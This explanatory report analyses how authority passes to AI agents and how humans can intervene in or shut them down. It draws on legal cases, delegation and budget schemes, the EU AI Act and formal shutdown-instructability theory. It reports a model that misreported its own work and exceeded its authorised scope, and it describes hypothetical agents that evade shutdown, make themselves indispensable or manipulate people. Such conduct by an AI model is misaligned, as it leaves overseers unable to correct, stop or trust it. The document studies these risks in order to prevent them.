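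Their ruling is narrow and leaves open whether Perplexity might, on other facts, control the assistant closely enough to count as entering, and whether it could be liable under other laws. A trade association for software companies complained that this creates "profound uncertainty" about when an operator answers for its agent, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). According to a footnote in the ruling, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

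Amazon has since turned to those terms. On 10 September, the appeal court rejected its request to reconsider the case (*Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, MediaPost, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had begun to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. Muse users saw a message saying that continued access by an unauthorised agent broke conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. When Amazon filed the new complaint, the courts in this case had not yet decided whether such conditions can keep out an agent that a customer has chosen.

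Hohfeld's distinctions resolve part of the conflict. Customers can authorise an assistant to spend their money, but they can't give away Amazon's right to decide who uses its computers. An assistant may therefore have authority to buy something for a customer but no authority to use Amazon's site to do it. The remaining dispute is whether a customer's own right to use the site includes using it through an assistant, which depends on the contract and on how far courts will enforce it.

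### An AI shopkeeper that hired two people

Andon Labs, an AI startup, opened a shop in San Francisco in 2026 and put an AI agent called Luna in charge. According to Moneywise, the company gave Luna a budget of $100,000 and access to a credit card. People had to sign the lease, but co-founder Lukas Petersson said that Luna otherwise had "full autonomy". However, Luna's autonomy is limited because Andon Labs staff approve significant purchases.

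Andon Labs says in a blog post, quoted by blooloop, that it let Luna do "whatever it wanted" with the shop, and that Luna then "posted job listings, held phone interviews and in the end made a hiring decision". PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* adds that Luna interviewed applicants over video calls with its camera off. When one applicant asked why, it replied that it was an AI and had no face. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna chose two full-time workers and that Andon Labs formally employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection.

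If someone at Andon Labs accepted the hires only after Luna had made the offers, that looks like ratification. Ratification may have been unnecessary, because an instruction to do whatever it wanted with a shop plausibly let Luna hire staff, and a human manager with the same instruction would probably have had actual authority to do so. Ratification also would not help an applicant who had accepted a job offer emailed by Luna if Andon Labs then disowned the offer.

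The applicant could rely on California's version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted. Under the Act, a person can form a contract with an "electronic agent", defined as a program that acts without an individual's review. The drafters' commentary treats the program as a tool and attributes its actions to whoever uses it. Andon Labs could hardly defend itself by showing that nobody had read the email. It could still argue about whether the message was an offer and whether its terms were definite enough, because the Act leaves those questions to ordinary contract law.

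Apparent authority supports the same conclusion, although courts would have to apply it by analogy because Luna isn't a legal person. The applicant's belief that Luna could hire people has to come from something Andon Labs did, so Luna's own assurance would not be enough. The company had put Luna in charge of a real shop and let it advertise jobs and conduct interviews, so even an applicant who knew that Luna was an AI could reasonably have believed that it was allowed to hire. That belief would be harder to defend if the advertisement had said that a person must approve every offer.

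Andon Labs would therefore probably be bound, but this might not help the applicant much, because most employment in California is at will and an employer can usually end it at any time without giving a reason. Suppliers may have more at stake. *On Running a Real Business*, an archived post in Luna's voice, mentions consignment deals, in which a shop sells goods that still belong to someone else. An artist who had left work at the shop would want the money or the work back, even if Andon Labs had never authorised the deal.

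## Authority passed from people to agents and between agents

The purchasing agent could start one sub-agent to buy filters and another to buy pumps, and the pump agent could hire an outside agent to negotiate with suppliers. The firm's managers may never have heard of the outside agent, although its promises could cost the firm money. To find out whether it has authority, they have to trace each delegation back to the person who set the 10,000-euro limit.

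### What a grant records

Each step in that chain is a grant of authority. A grant that a computer can check needs at least seven fields. The table shows what the firm might give its purchasing agent and what that agent might pass on.

| Field | Purchasing agent's grant | Filter agent's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Grantor | Head of purchasing, for the firm | Purchasing agent |
| Delegate | Purchasing agent | Filter agent |
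| Actions | Place and cancel orders | Place orders |
| Objects | Spare parts | Filters |
| Limits | 10,000 euros a month | 6,000 euros a month |
| Expiry | 31 December | 30 November |
| Right to delegate further | Yes | No |

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller record as part of a design for payments by people and agents. The record adds the purpose of the grant, the permitted counterparties, the thresholds above which a person must approve, and the conditions for revoking the grant. All five authors are executives of ChainIT, the company whose technology the paper describes.

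A grant must also come from someone who holds the authority being granted. If an IT administrator with no authority over purchasing fills in all seven fields, the agent has permission but not authority. Blackburn and colleagues therefore tie every grant to a company record of who may act, within what limits, and who may delegate.

Sources differ on whether an approval can expand a grant. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, defines an approval as an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or expands a grant. In ChainIT's design, an approval covers one transaction and leaves the grant unchanged. Suppose a director approves an agent's purchase of a 12,000-euro pump in November. The agent might be able to buy another in December without asking under the survey's definition, but it could not under ChainIT's.

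### The subset rule

Security engineers use the term attenuation for the rule that a delegate never receives more authority than the delegator holds. To state it exactly, let S(g) be the scope of a grant g, meaning the set of all the specific acts it allows, such as ordering 20 filters for 300 euros on 3 November. If a person issues grant g₀ to an agent, which issues g₁ to a sub-agent, and so on down to gₙ, the rule is:

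S(gₙ) ⊆ … ⊆ S(g₁) ⊆ S(g₀)

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in", so every grant further up the chain also allows whatever the last agent may do. The filter agent's grant meets this condition because filters are spare parts, 6,000 is less than 10,000, and November comes before December. Each grant except the last must also include the right to delegate.

The rule lets a delegate pass on everything it has. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes a tighter limit, giving a sub-agent only the resources its own task requires. An attacker who takes over the filter agent could then do little besides buy filters. The framework also suggests limiting the right to delegate, because an agent that buys filters competently may still misjudge which other agents to trust.

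An agent can receive authority through more than one chain of delegation. An outside agent might work for two departments, with a grant from payroll to read salaries and another from purchasing to email suppliers. Each grant passes the subset test, but an agent that combines them can email salaries to a supplier, which is a new version of the confused deputy. Blackburn and colleagues want an agent's effective authority to be the intersection of all the constraints on it, never their union. But if software intersected these two grants, the agent could do nothing, so the software has to track which grant each act relies on.

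### How 10,000 euros becomes 12,000

Suppose the purchasing agent gives the filter agent and the pump agent 6,000 euros each. Both grants pass the subset test, because any set of purchases worth at most 6,000 euros is also worth at most 10,000. Yet the two sub-agents can spend 12,000 euros between them without either exceeding its grant.

The test compares each grant with the one above it, and never compares the sub-agents' grants with each other. Budgets need a further condition. If the purchasing agent has a limit of B, keeps b₀ for its own purchases and gives its sub-agents b₁ to bₙ, then:

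b₀ + b₁ + … + bₙ ≤ B

In this case, 0 + 6,000 + 6,000 is more than 10,000. Further delegation makes the problem worse. If both sub-agents could also delegate and each gave its full 6,000 euros to three more agents, every link would still pass the subset test, but the six agents at the bottom could spend 36,000 euros in total.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and identifies two main unresolved gaps. The first is "aggregation bounds", roughly limits on the combined effect of separately permitted actions, and the second is enforcement while the agent is running.

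The simplest fix is to give each sub-agent 5,000 euros. This is safe but wasteful, because the pump agent can't buy a 7,000-euro pump even if the filter agent has spent only 1,000.

A shared balance avoids the waste, but only if the software handles simultaneous requests correctly. If both sub-agents read a balance of 10,000 euros at the same moment and each then places an order for 6,000, the firm spends 12,000 even though both read the balance correctly. Blackburn and colleagues note that two people releasing payments at the same moment can exceed a limit in the same way.

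The budget service therefore has to check the balance and set the money aside in one step that no other request can interrupt. When the filter agent asks for 6,000 euros, the service reserves that sum and leaves 4,000 available. The pump agent's request for 6,000 then fails, so the pump agent has to ask for less or wait. If the supplier accepts the filter order, the service records the reserved money as spent. If the supplier refuses, the service returns the money to the balance. The total spent and reserved never exceeds 10,000 euros.

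This works only if every purchase goes through the budget service. A sub-agent that also knows a company card number can spend outside it.

Sometimes the supplier doesn't reply, and the agent can't tell whether the order went through. If it tries again, it may buy the filters twice. If the service releases the reservation, the pump agent may spend money that has already been spent on the filters. Blackburn and colleagues treat this as an unknown state, in which the software must find out what happened before it submits anything new. It can check if each order has a unique reference that the supplier can look up.

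### When someone revokes a grant during an order

Suppose the head of purchasing revokes the agent's grant at 02:13, a minute before it orders the obsolete part. The order should fail, but it may still succeed if the payment service relies on a stored copy of the list of valid grants. In ChainIT's design, the service may use a copy if:

current time − time of the copy ≤ maximum age

If the copy was made at 02:12 and the maximum age is five minutes, the service can accept the revoked grant until 02:17. The design requires a live check for the riskiest payments, such as those to new payees.

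Even a live check leaves a short gap between the check and the order. The service could confirm the grant at 02:14:00, the head of purchasing could revoke it a second later, and the order could go out a second after that. The firm has to decide at which moment the grant must be valid. If it picks the moment just before the order goes out, a later revocation stops only later orders. To undo this order, the firm has to cancel it with the supplier before 02:24. Because of apparent authority, the supplier may also have a claim to payment for an order that arrived after the revocation.

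Revocation has to reach the sub-agents too. Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent can carry on after its parent has changed its plan, and that a queued message can outlast the approval that authorised it. Tomašev and colleagues would immediately invalidate active tokens across the whole delegation chain in response to suspicious behaviour.

That could cut off too much. If the warehouse and the maintenance department use the same price-comparison agent, a decision by the warehouse shouldn't stop maintenance's work. VERA, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, treats delegations as links in a graph and can revoke one link at a time. A shared agent keeps its access as long as another independent path supports it.

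Revoking an agent's authority and shutting the agent down are separate powers. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, observes that different parties may hold them, as when a vendor runs an agent for a customer. The customer can revoke the agent's authority to act, and the vendor can shut it down. If only the customer acts, the agent keeps running and may keep trying to buy things. If only the vendor acts, sub-agents elsewhere may still hold valid grants.

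### From a goal to a scope that software can check

A grant can pass all these tests and still let the agent order the obsolete part. The firm wanted its agent to keep the warehouse stocked, but a payment service can't check an order against that goal until someone turns the goal into conditions.

Permission to place "any order within the monthly limit" allows an order for the obsolete part, as does permission to order "any part in the catalogue" if nobody has updated the catalogue. Permission to order "any part the workshop has used in the past year" blocks the obsolete part, but also blocks the first spare part for a new machine. The firm could add an exception for new machines, but it would probably discover the next omission when another order went wrong.

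Zhou and Zhang trace the problem to the agent's freedom to choose how it reaches a goal, because different methods can require different authority. In their example, an assistant preparing a report from approved records could process them locally or send them to an online service, which would disclose them to another party. A user who asks for the report has not obviously agreed to that disclosure.

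Several research projects try to derive the conditions automatically. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) outlines a way to translate permissions in ordinary language into access rules that people can audit. Other systems select the permissions that the agent's proposed plan needs. This keeps the agent to its plan, but the permissions will also cover any obsolete part of that plan.

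Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, doubt that anyone can list the permitted actions in advance, because agents come up with new ones. They think it is more practical to limit which resources an agent can reach, for example by letting it edit proposals but not budgets. This would help less in the warehouse, where the same catalogue lists both useful and useless parts.

A valid token doesn't solve the problem either. Its signature shows who issued it and that nobody has altered it since. If the issuer wrote "any part" when the manager meant "any part we need", the signed token still contains the mistake. Surapani and colleagues similarly write that an agent may hold a valid token but lack sufficient delegated authority for a specific request.

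The gap can widen as work moves down a chain. "Keep the warehouse stocked" might become "restock everything on this list" and then "get the best price for 50 units of this part". Each instruction comes with narrower permissions, but the agent negotiating the price has no way to find out that the part is obsolete. Tomašev and colleagues warn that small mismatches with the original intent can spread through a chain if every agent simply complies. They want agents to challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person to confirm them. Attenuation can't catch these mismatches because it compares permissions rather than purposes.

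### What OpenAI's scope tests had to assume

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes two ways in which the model was worse than its predecessor. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it had trouble with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would proceed with a task without asking for permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even if this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) also reports that the model went beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

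OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the series, had already described a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when it faces a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in production, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

Testers must decide what the model had authority to do before they can calculate such a percentage. This is fairly easy if the task names a target, because they can count any action against a different target as a failure. Deciding when the model should have asked for permission is harder. If a user tells a coding agent to fix a fault and the agent installs a new software library to do it, two testers might score the run differently because one thinks the request covered whatever the repair needed and the other thinks new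 software always requires permission.

The 02:14 order would likewise pass or fail depending on whether the tester counts the purpose of the spending limit as part of the scope. A company could therefore improve a model's score by redefining the scope, without changing the model's behaviour.

Comparisons between models are more reliable, provided that testers apply the same definition to each. OpenAI also ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, in which GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A rough definition may likewise have been good enough to show that GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse. Such a definition would be much less useful to a customer who wants to know whether the next model will stay within the customer's own limits.

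### What counts as proof of authority

Testing a model before release can show how it tends to behave, but a supplier that receives an order needs evidence about that particular order. The main proposals differ on what this evidence should be.

South and colleagues use a signed credential to let an outside service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has the necessary permissions. Their scheme extends OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets people connect an app to an account, such as their calendar, without giving the app their password. Someone who wants an agent to book a flight could put a card number in its instructions and tell it to stick to a budget, but this relies on the model obeying and resisting attacks. Under the scheme, the agent instead gets permission to buy from particular booking services, which store the card securely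 and can enforce a spending limit.

The credential can also list what the agent cannot do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The portal gives it every record, including a specialist's video, but the agent can process only text. It recommends a diagnosis with a standard caveat that the doctor overlooks. If the credential had listed the limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

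Ibrahim and Li object that a token's contents stay fixed once someone has issued it, and that long chains of delegation need tokens nested inside tokens. They keep delegations in a graph instead, in which people, agents and resources are points and relations such as "owner" are links. To decide whether an agent may read a file, the software follows the links to find everyone who may read it, and then looks for the agent in that set:

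Check(u, ℓ, o) is true exactly when u ∈ Users(o, ℓ)

Here u is the agent, ℓ is the relation ("reader") and o is the file. A link can have a condition. For example, an email agent may read an employee's mailbox only inside the company network. If the condition isn't met, the software ignores the link. The graph adds to a firm's existing access rules without replacing them, so the agent still can't do what those rules forbid.

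The paper includes formal proofs, along with measurements of how much the extra checks slow the software down on large artificial graphs. These help assess whether the software applies the links correctly and quickly, but they can't show that an administrator drew the right links.

ChainIT's Authority Protocol requires fresh proof for each transaction. When an agent proposes a payment, separate software computes a digest, a short code derived from the payer, payee, amount, purpose and other details. Changing any of these produces a different digest. The software then issues a credential that works once, for that digest only. Before the payment goes through, the software checks ten conditions, including whether the grant is still valid, whether the budget service has reserved the money and whether the digest matches.

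This protects well against changes made between approval and payment, such as new bank details on an invoice that a director has already approved. It can also confirm that nobody has altered the stated purpose, but it cannot confirm that the purchase serves that purpose. Blackburn and colleagues present a design rather than trial results, so its reliability in use is still unknown.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest tokens that each holder can restrict further before passing them on. An agent with access to a shared drive could add "only the Project X folder" and "read only" to its token before giving it to a sub-agent. They base this on existing designs such as macaroons, in which each new signature is computed from the previous signature and the added restriction, so later holders can't remove earlier restrictions.

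In their framework, evidence also passes back up the chain. If agent A hires B, and B hires C, then B checks C's work and sends A a signed report. A doesn't monitor C and has to trust B's checking, so the paper suggests that an independent party certify it. The paper offers its additions to existing protocols as illustrations, not a finished standard.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, relies on the model itself to judge which instructions have authority. Its 2025 versions ranked instructions by source: OpenAI first, then the developer who built the application, then the user. Text from web pages and tools had no authority by default. A model that followed this ranking would ignore a supplier's hidden instruction to order 50 units.

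The model therefore treats an instruction's place in the conversation as proof of its authority. That place does not show whether the person typing may spend the firm's money. The ranking also works only if the model applies it correctly, whereas a payment service can refuse an order regardless of how the model has interpreted its instructions.

### Checking the purchase instead of the agent

These proposals may all focus too much on the agent. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) argues that institutions have controlled doctors, judges and financial officers by requiring independent evidence when they act, not by monitoring how they think. For example, a prescription for a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid registration.

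He proposes the same arrangement for agents. The agent declares what it intends to do, and a central service replies with a unique identifier and a list of facts to establish. The agent then collects signed statements of these facts from separate sources. Every statement includes the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse one from an earlier action. The central service checks the signatures and allows the action only if a fixed policy permits it. In his example of a software release, the policy requires that the tests passed, at least two people approved the code and a scan found no serious security flaws.

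This approach could have stopped the 02:14 order. The firm might require one statement from the stock system that supplies are low and another from the engineering department's database that the part is still in use. The agent could not have obtained the second statement, even though its grant was valid and its budget was sufficient.

Someone would still have had to think of that requirement beforehand, and the database would have to be right. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the central service can verify who signed a statement but not whether it is true. His model also can't verify that the declared intention matches what the principal wants, or stop an agent from reaching a harmful goal through a series of legitimate steps. Collecting the statements also takes time, which may be reasonable for a prescription but excessive for a box of screws.

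The table applies each proposal to the purchasing agent. The last column assumes that the firm adds no other checks.

| Proposal | Accepts as proof | Could still let through |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | A signed credential that links the agent to a user and lists its permissions | An obsolete part, if the permission covers all parts |
| Ibrahim and Li | Valid links between the user, the agent and the resource | Two orders that together exceed the budget, if nothing counts the total |
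| Blackburn and colleagues | A current grant, reserved money and a single-use credential for the exact payment | An obsolete part from an approved supplier |
| Tomašev and colleagues | A token no broader than its parent, with signed reports from each delegator | Poor work by a sub-agent that its delegator failed to check |
| OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) | The source of the instruction | An order from an employee with no right to buy |
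| Salfeld-Nebgen | Independent statements that the required facts hold | An unnecessary order that meets every listed requirement |

Independent evidence can't replace a grant. Low stock and a current part number show that an order would be sensible, but they don't give an agent the right to place it. Salfeld-Nebgen's own prescribing example includes a check on the prescriber's licence, so authority is still one of the facts to establish. The firm probably needs both a grant and evidence about the purchase when an order is expensive or irreversible, but a grant and a shared budget may be enough for cheap parts that it can return.

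## Intervention: which changes to a system's behaviour count

Even if a firm checks every grant of authority, it will sometimes want to change what its agent is doing. Most people would say that a manager who cancels the 02:14 order at 02:20 has intervened. They would probably disagree about a manager who clicks "approve", a spending limit that software enforces, or an engineer who retrains the agent the following month. Scientists, designers and legislators have defined intervention differently for their own purposes, so which of these cases count depends on the definition used.

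### Setting a variable from outside

The most general definition comes from research on causation. The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents a system as a structural causal model, which is a set of equations saying which variables determine which others. According to Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, the simplest intervention forces one variable to take a fixed value, written do(X = x). Normally, an equation determines X:

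X = f(direct causes of X, random disturbance)

The intervention replaces this equation with X = x and leaves all the others as they were.

Pearl uses a barometer to illustrate the difference between observing and intervening. A low reading is evidence that a storm is coming, but someone who forces the needle down learns nothing about the weather, because air pressure no longer determines the reading.

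For the purchasing agent, X could be whether an order goes ahead. The agent's choice and the spending limit normally determine this, but if the manager cancels the order, X is "cancelled" whatever the agent chose. An intervention on X can affect only what depends on X, so the cancellation prevents the delivery but does not change the reasoning that led to the order.

Under this definition, an intervention doesn't have to come from a person, since a power cut or another program can also set a variable from outside. What counts as outside depends on the model. If an analyst adds an equation for the manager, such as "the manager cancels whenever an alert mentions an obsolete part", the cancellation becomes part of how the system normally works.

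The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a stricter definition by the philosopher James Woodward, for finding out whether X causes Y. Among other conditions, nothing that prompts the intervention may also affect Y by another route. Suppose a manager delays an order because a storm is coming, and the storm also blocks the roads. The parts arrive late, but nobody can tell how much the manager's decision contributed, so the delay fails Woodward's test. The test is useful for designing experiments, but it would be a poor basis for a rule about stopping agents, because people who oversee machines often act for reasons that also affect the outcome.

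### A temporary exception

In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) counts almost the same case as an intervention, with someone delaying a warehouse order until a storm has passed. Herrmann, who writes about the design of workplace technology, defines an intervention as an unplanned act of human control that changes an automated process for a limited time or a single case, after which automation resumes. This definition excludes lasting reconfiguration. It also excludes emergency stops, because someone has to restart the system afterwards.

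Herrmann excludes emergency stops for a practical reason. Some truck drivers switch off their brake assistant because it brakes unnecessarily when cars join the motorway just ahead of them, and they occasionally forget to switch it back on. An intervention button would suspend the assistant for a preset time and signal when it was working again.

A change that lasts is a reconfiguration rather than an intervention. Someone who turns a knob on an office coffee machine to get one stronger cup has intervened, but if the machine keeps the new setting for the next person, they have reconfigured it.

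An intervention's change to the system has to be temporary, but its effects can last, so a cancelled order can stay cancelled. Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by how much planning they require. Rejecting an AI system's decision belongs to the first level. The fifth includes delaying certain types of orders until a supplier has updated its warranties. This is close to reconfiguration, and the main difference seems to be that the delay ends.

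The definition works well for designing a pause button, but using it in a law would be risky because a company could provide every kind of intervention Herrmann describes and still have no emergency stop.

### From flagging a case to redesigning the system

A much broader definition came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define intervention as the action people take when monitoring reveals a risk, such as correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision, or retraining or redesigning the system.

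They divide oversight into at least three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an AI-generated report about one patient, which is real-time oversight. A developer who notices that the system has become less accurate over many cases might retrain it, which is systemic oversight. At the third layer, a compliance officer might require retraining because of patient reports.

Flagging a case counts even though it need not change the system's behaviour. If the manager flags the obsolete part for a colleague to check in the morning, the parts will still arrive. In other ways, the definition is narrower than Pearl's, because it requires a person and a risk. A manager who tells the agent to buy from a local supplier out of loyalty has changed what it does, but probably hasn't intervened in this sense.

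It is unclear whether, under the definition, a person who sees an order and lets it through has intervened. Gaube and colleagues call intervention an action, but they include doing nothing as an option when they describe how overseers decide on interventions.

### The wording of Article 14

Article 14(4)(d) of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets human overseers decide, "in any particular situation, not to use the high-risk AI system". Overseers must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output". Both requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

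Under point (e), which covers the running system, overseers must be able to "intervene in the operation" of the system or to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, which has to leave it "in a safe state".

The Act therefore lists overriding an output separately from intervening, although Herrmann and Gaube and colleagues treat overriding as a kind of intervention. The "or" in point (e) is also ambiguous. It could mean that a stop button is one way to intervene, or that a provider may offer either a stop button or some other means of intervention. A provider whose system has only a stop button would prefer the second reading. Stopping must leave the system in a safe state, which rules out some crude stop buttons. For example, cutting the power to a system that manages an electricity network could be more dangerous than leaving it on.

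Recital 73 adds that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". It separately calls for mechanisms to help people decide "if, when and how to intervene". A fixed spending limit therefore seems to be a form of human oversight but not an intervention. The Act leaves much of this detail to standards bodies.

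### Control, oversight and a factory inspector

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight by timing and by level, though company policies often use the terms interchangeably. Control means technical and operational measures that people take before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, such as setting a hard limit on what the system can do or having a person make a real decision about each action. Oversight happens afterwards or at the level of policy, and it aims to detect failures, repair them or discourage future ones. Examples include reviewing past decisions, hearing appeals and imposing liability.

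Oversight and control often depend on each other. An alarm that alerts a person to an anomaly before it causes harm is a form of oversight, but the person still needs a means of control to prevent the harm.

In Manheim and Homewood's factory example, an automated line makes products and a human inspector rejects the faulty ones. The same inspection counts as oversight or control depending on what "the system" includes. If it includes only the automated line, the inspector is reviewing finished output, which is oversight. If it includes both the line and the inspector, no product has left the system at the time of inspection, so the inspector is part of its control.

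They let managers decide where the boundary lies, but they don't regard the choice as mere wording. If the inspector is inside the system, an assessor has to evaluate the line and the inspector together. A company should therefore record which boundary it has chosen and what the inspection is for.

The same ambiguity affects the purchasing firm, where two auditors could agree on the facts and still classify a manager's cancellation of the order at 02:20 differently. An auditor who defines the system as the agent alone would call the cancellation a correction, because the agent has already acted. An auditor who defines it as the whole purchasing process would call the cancellation control, because that process continues until the supplier stops accepting cancellations at 02:24.

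### Five modes of human override

Some engineers avoid the general words and list specific powers instead. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, propose a layer of software that supervises AI agents controlling robots. It supports five modes of human authority:

| Mode | What a person can do |
|---|---|
| Approval-required | Confirm an action before it starts |
| Approval-on-escalation | Confirm only high-risk actions |
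| Interrupt-enabled | Pause or stop the robot at any time |
| Takeover-enabled | Control the robot directly |
| Review-only | Inspect what happened afterwards |

The list of modes is more useful to a programmer than the phrase "a human can intervene", because each mode needs a different interface. A review-only mode, for instance, requires good records but no stop button.

Qin and colleagues use "intervene" for a separate function that runs automatically. It responds to signs of trouble while the robot is working and returns one of five results: continue, pause, stop, roll back or hand over to a person. Software can therefore intervene by itself, and letting the robot continue can count as an intervention. In simulated trials, the monitoring software detected 61.3 per cent of the violations that arose during a task. This is weak evidence about real robots, because the researchers had set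 the simulated detectors' average sensitivity to 60 per cent.

### When a stop command gives control

A system can have a working stop button and still escape human control if it influences whether anyone presses the button. Carey and Everitt (2023) address this problem in *Human Control*, which gives the most exact of these definitions but covers only instructions to shut down. They imagine a future chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. When someone asks it to stop, it could open a new chat window and continue. It could also steer the conversation so that the person never asks. It might then obey every stop command it received and still keep people talking against their interests.

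Their model uses three main variables. H is the human's instruction, and H = 0 is a request to shut down. S = 0 means that the system and any sub-agents have shut down. U is the value of the outcome to the human, with zero as a neutral level, and U₀ is the value if the system shuts down. An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** a request to shut down always leads to shutdown. P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
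- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever the available information, i, makes continuing worse on average than stopping. If E[U | i] < E[U₀ | i], then H = 0. The agent has to behave in such a way that this holds with probability 1.
- **Caution:** shutting down does no harm on average. E[U₀] ≥ 0.

The first condition uses Pearl's do-operator because it concerns what would happen if someone requested shutdown, whether or not anyone does. Without the operator, an agent that would ignore every request could satisfy the condition by making sure it never received one.

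Caution closes another loophole, in which an agent makes itself indispensable. If the purchasing agent held the only copy of the firm's supplier list, shutting it down might leave the warehouse without parts, so a vigilant manager would have good reason to leave it running.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable agent is never harmful on average, meaning E[U] ≥ 0. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so the human gets U₀, the utility of shutdown. In every other situation, the expected outcome is at least as good as U₀. Therefore E[U] ≥ E[U₀], and caution ensures that E[U₀] ≥ 0.

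To see why obedience is not enough, suppose that half of the purchasing agent's orders are worth 2,000 euros each to the firm and the other half lose 8,000 euros each. The manager can shut the agent down before it sends an order, at no cost. If the alerts describe the orders accurately, the manager blocks all the bad ones, and the average value is:

0.5 × 2,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 1,000 euros

Now suppose every alert reads "routine restocking" and the manager trusts it. Every order goes through, and the average becomes:

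0.5 × 2,000 − 0.5 × 8,000 = −3,000 euros

The agent is equally obedient in both cases, because it would have shut down if the manager had asked. Vigilance fails in the second case. An alert that is the same for every order carries no information, so the manager should have expected an average loss of 3,000 euros and stopped every order.

But the theorem concerns only averages. If just one order in ten were bad, the uninformative alerts would give an average of 0.9 × 2,000 − 0.1 × 8,000 = 1,000 euros. The manager would then count as vigilant without stopping any orders, and the firm would keep buying useless parts.

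Carey and Everitt also acknowledge that their definition allows some manipulation. An agent that cured cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power could still satisfy it, as long as the overall result was good enough that a vigilant person would let the agent continue.

The conditions for shutdown instructability apply to an agent together with a particular human, so a firm that buys a shutdown instructable agent cannot assume it will remain one under a different manager. The conditions are also difficult to engineer, because vigilance and caution depend on what is truly valuable to the human. A designer who could specify that completely would have much less need for a stop command.

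### What later work has changed

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates the three conditions but assumes that the human is vigilant, whereas Carey and Everitt require the agent to ensure that the human is. Nayebi also proves that an agent that accepts correction and shutdown can still be harmful on average, and that a beneficial agent can resist them. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, which requires vigilance and caution as well as obedience.

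Nayebi's own design puts deference to humans above every other goal. In its one-round version, the agent always waits for a human response before acting, so the purchasing agent would ask for approval of every order. Nayebi also extends the guarantee to agents that take many steps and create sub-agents. When learning and planning are imperfect, the guarantee only limits the probability of failure.

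Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) relax the definition in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*. They require only that an agent eventually reach a shutdown state it can't leave, even if it resists for a while first. This weaker definition lets them prove that some agents which shut down in one setting will also do so in a slightly different one. However, a purchasing agent with a ten-minute cancellation window could meet the definition and still shut down after the window had closed.

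*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) revises a different definition, Elliott Thornley's, which says that an agent should neither prevent nor cause the pressing of its shutdown button. Thorstad replaces the button with any request to shut down, limits the requirement to specified circumstances, and drops the ban on causing such requests, because it may be desirable for an agent about to do serious harm to encourage people to stop it. If a purchasing agent warned the manager about its own obsolete order so that the manager would shut the agent down, it would break Thornley's rule but not Thorstad's.

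*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it will accept updates to that goal. Such updates are closer to retraining than to shutdown.

### The definitions applied to seven cases

The table applies the main definitions to the purchasing agent. It assumes that the firm now holds large orders until a manager approves them. The model used for Pearl's column includes this approval step and the spending limit, but not the stop button, the second AI or changes to the agent's instructions. Article 14 might not cover a warehouse purchasing agent, so its column shows how the wording would apply if the agent were a high-risk system. Manheim and Homewood's column treats the manager as part of the system. Carey and Everitt's column shows whether each act is a human request to shut down.

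| Case | Pearl | Herrmann | Gaube and colleagues | Article 14 | Manheim and Homewood | Carey and Everitt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking "approve" | No | No | Doubtful | No | Control, if the manager really decides | No |
| Declining to approve | No | Yes | Yes, if the manager sees a risk | Overriding an output | Control | No |
| Pressing stop after the payment has cleared | Yes | No, if someone must restart the agent | Yes | Stopping | Control over later orders only | Yes |
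| An automatic spending limit | No | No | No | No | Control | No |
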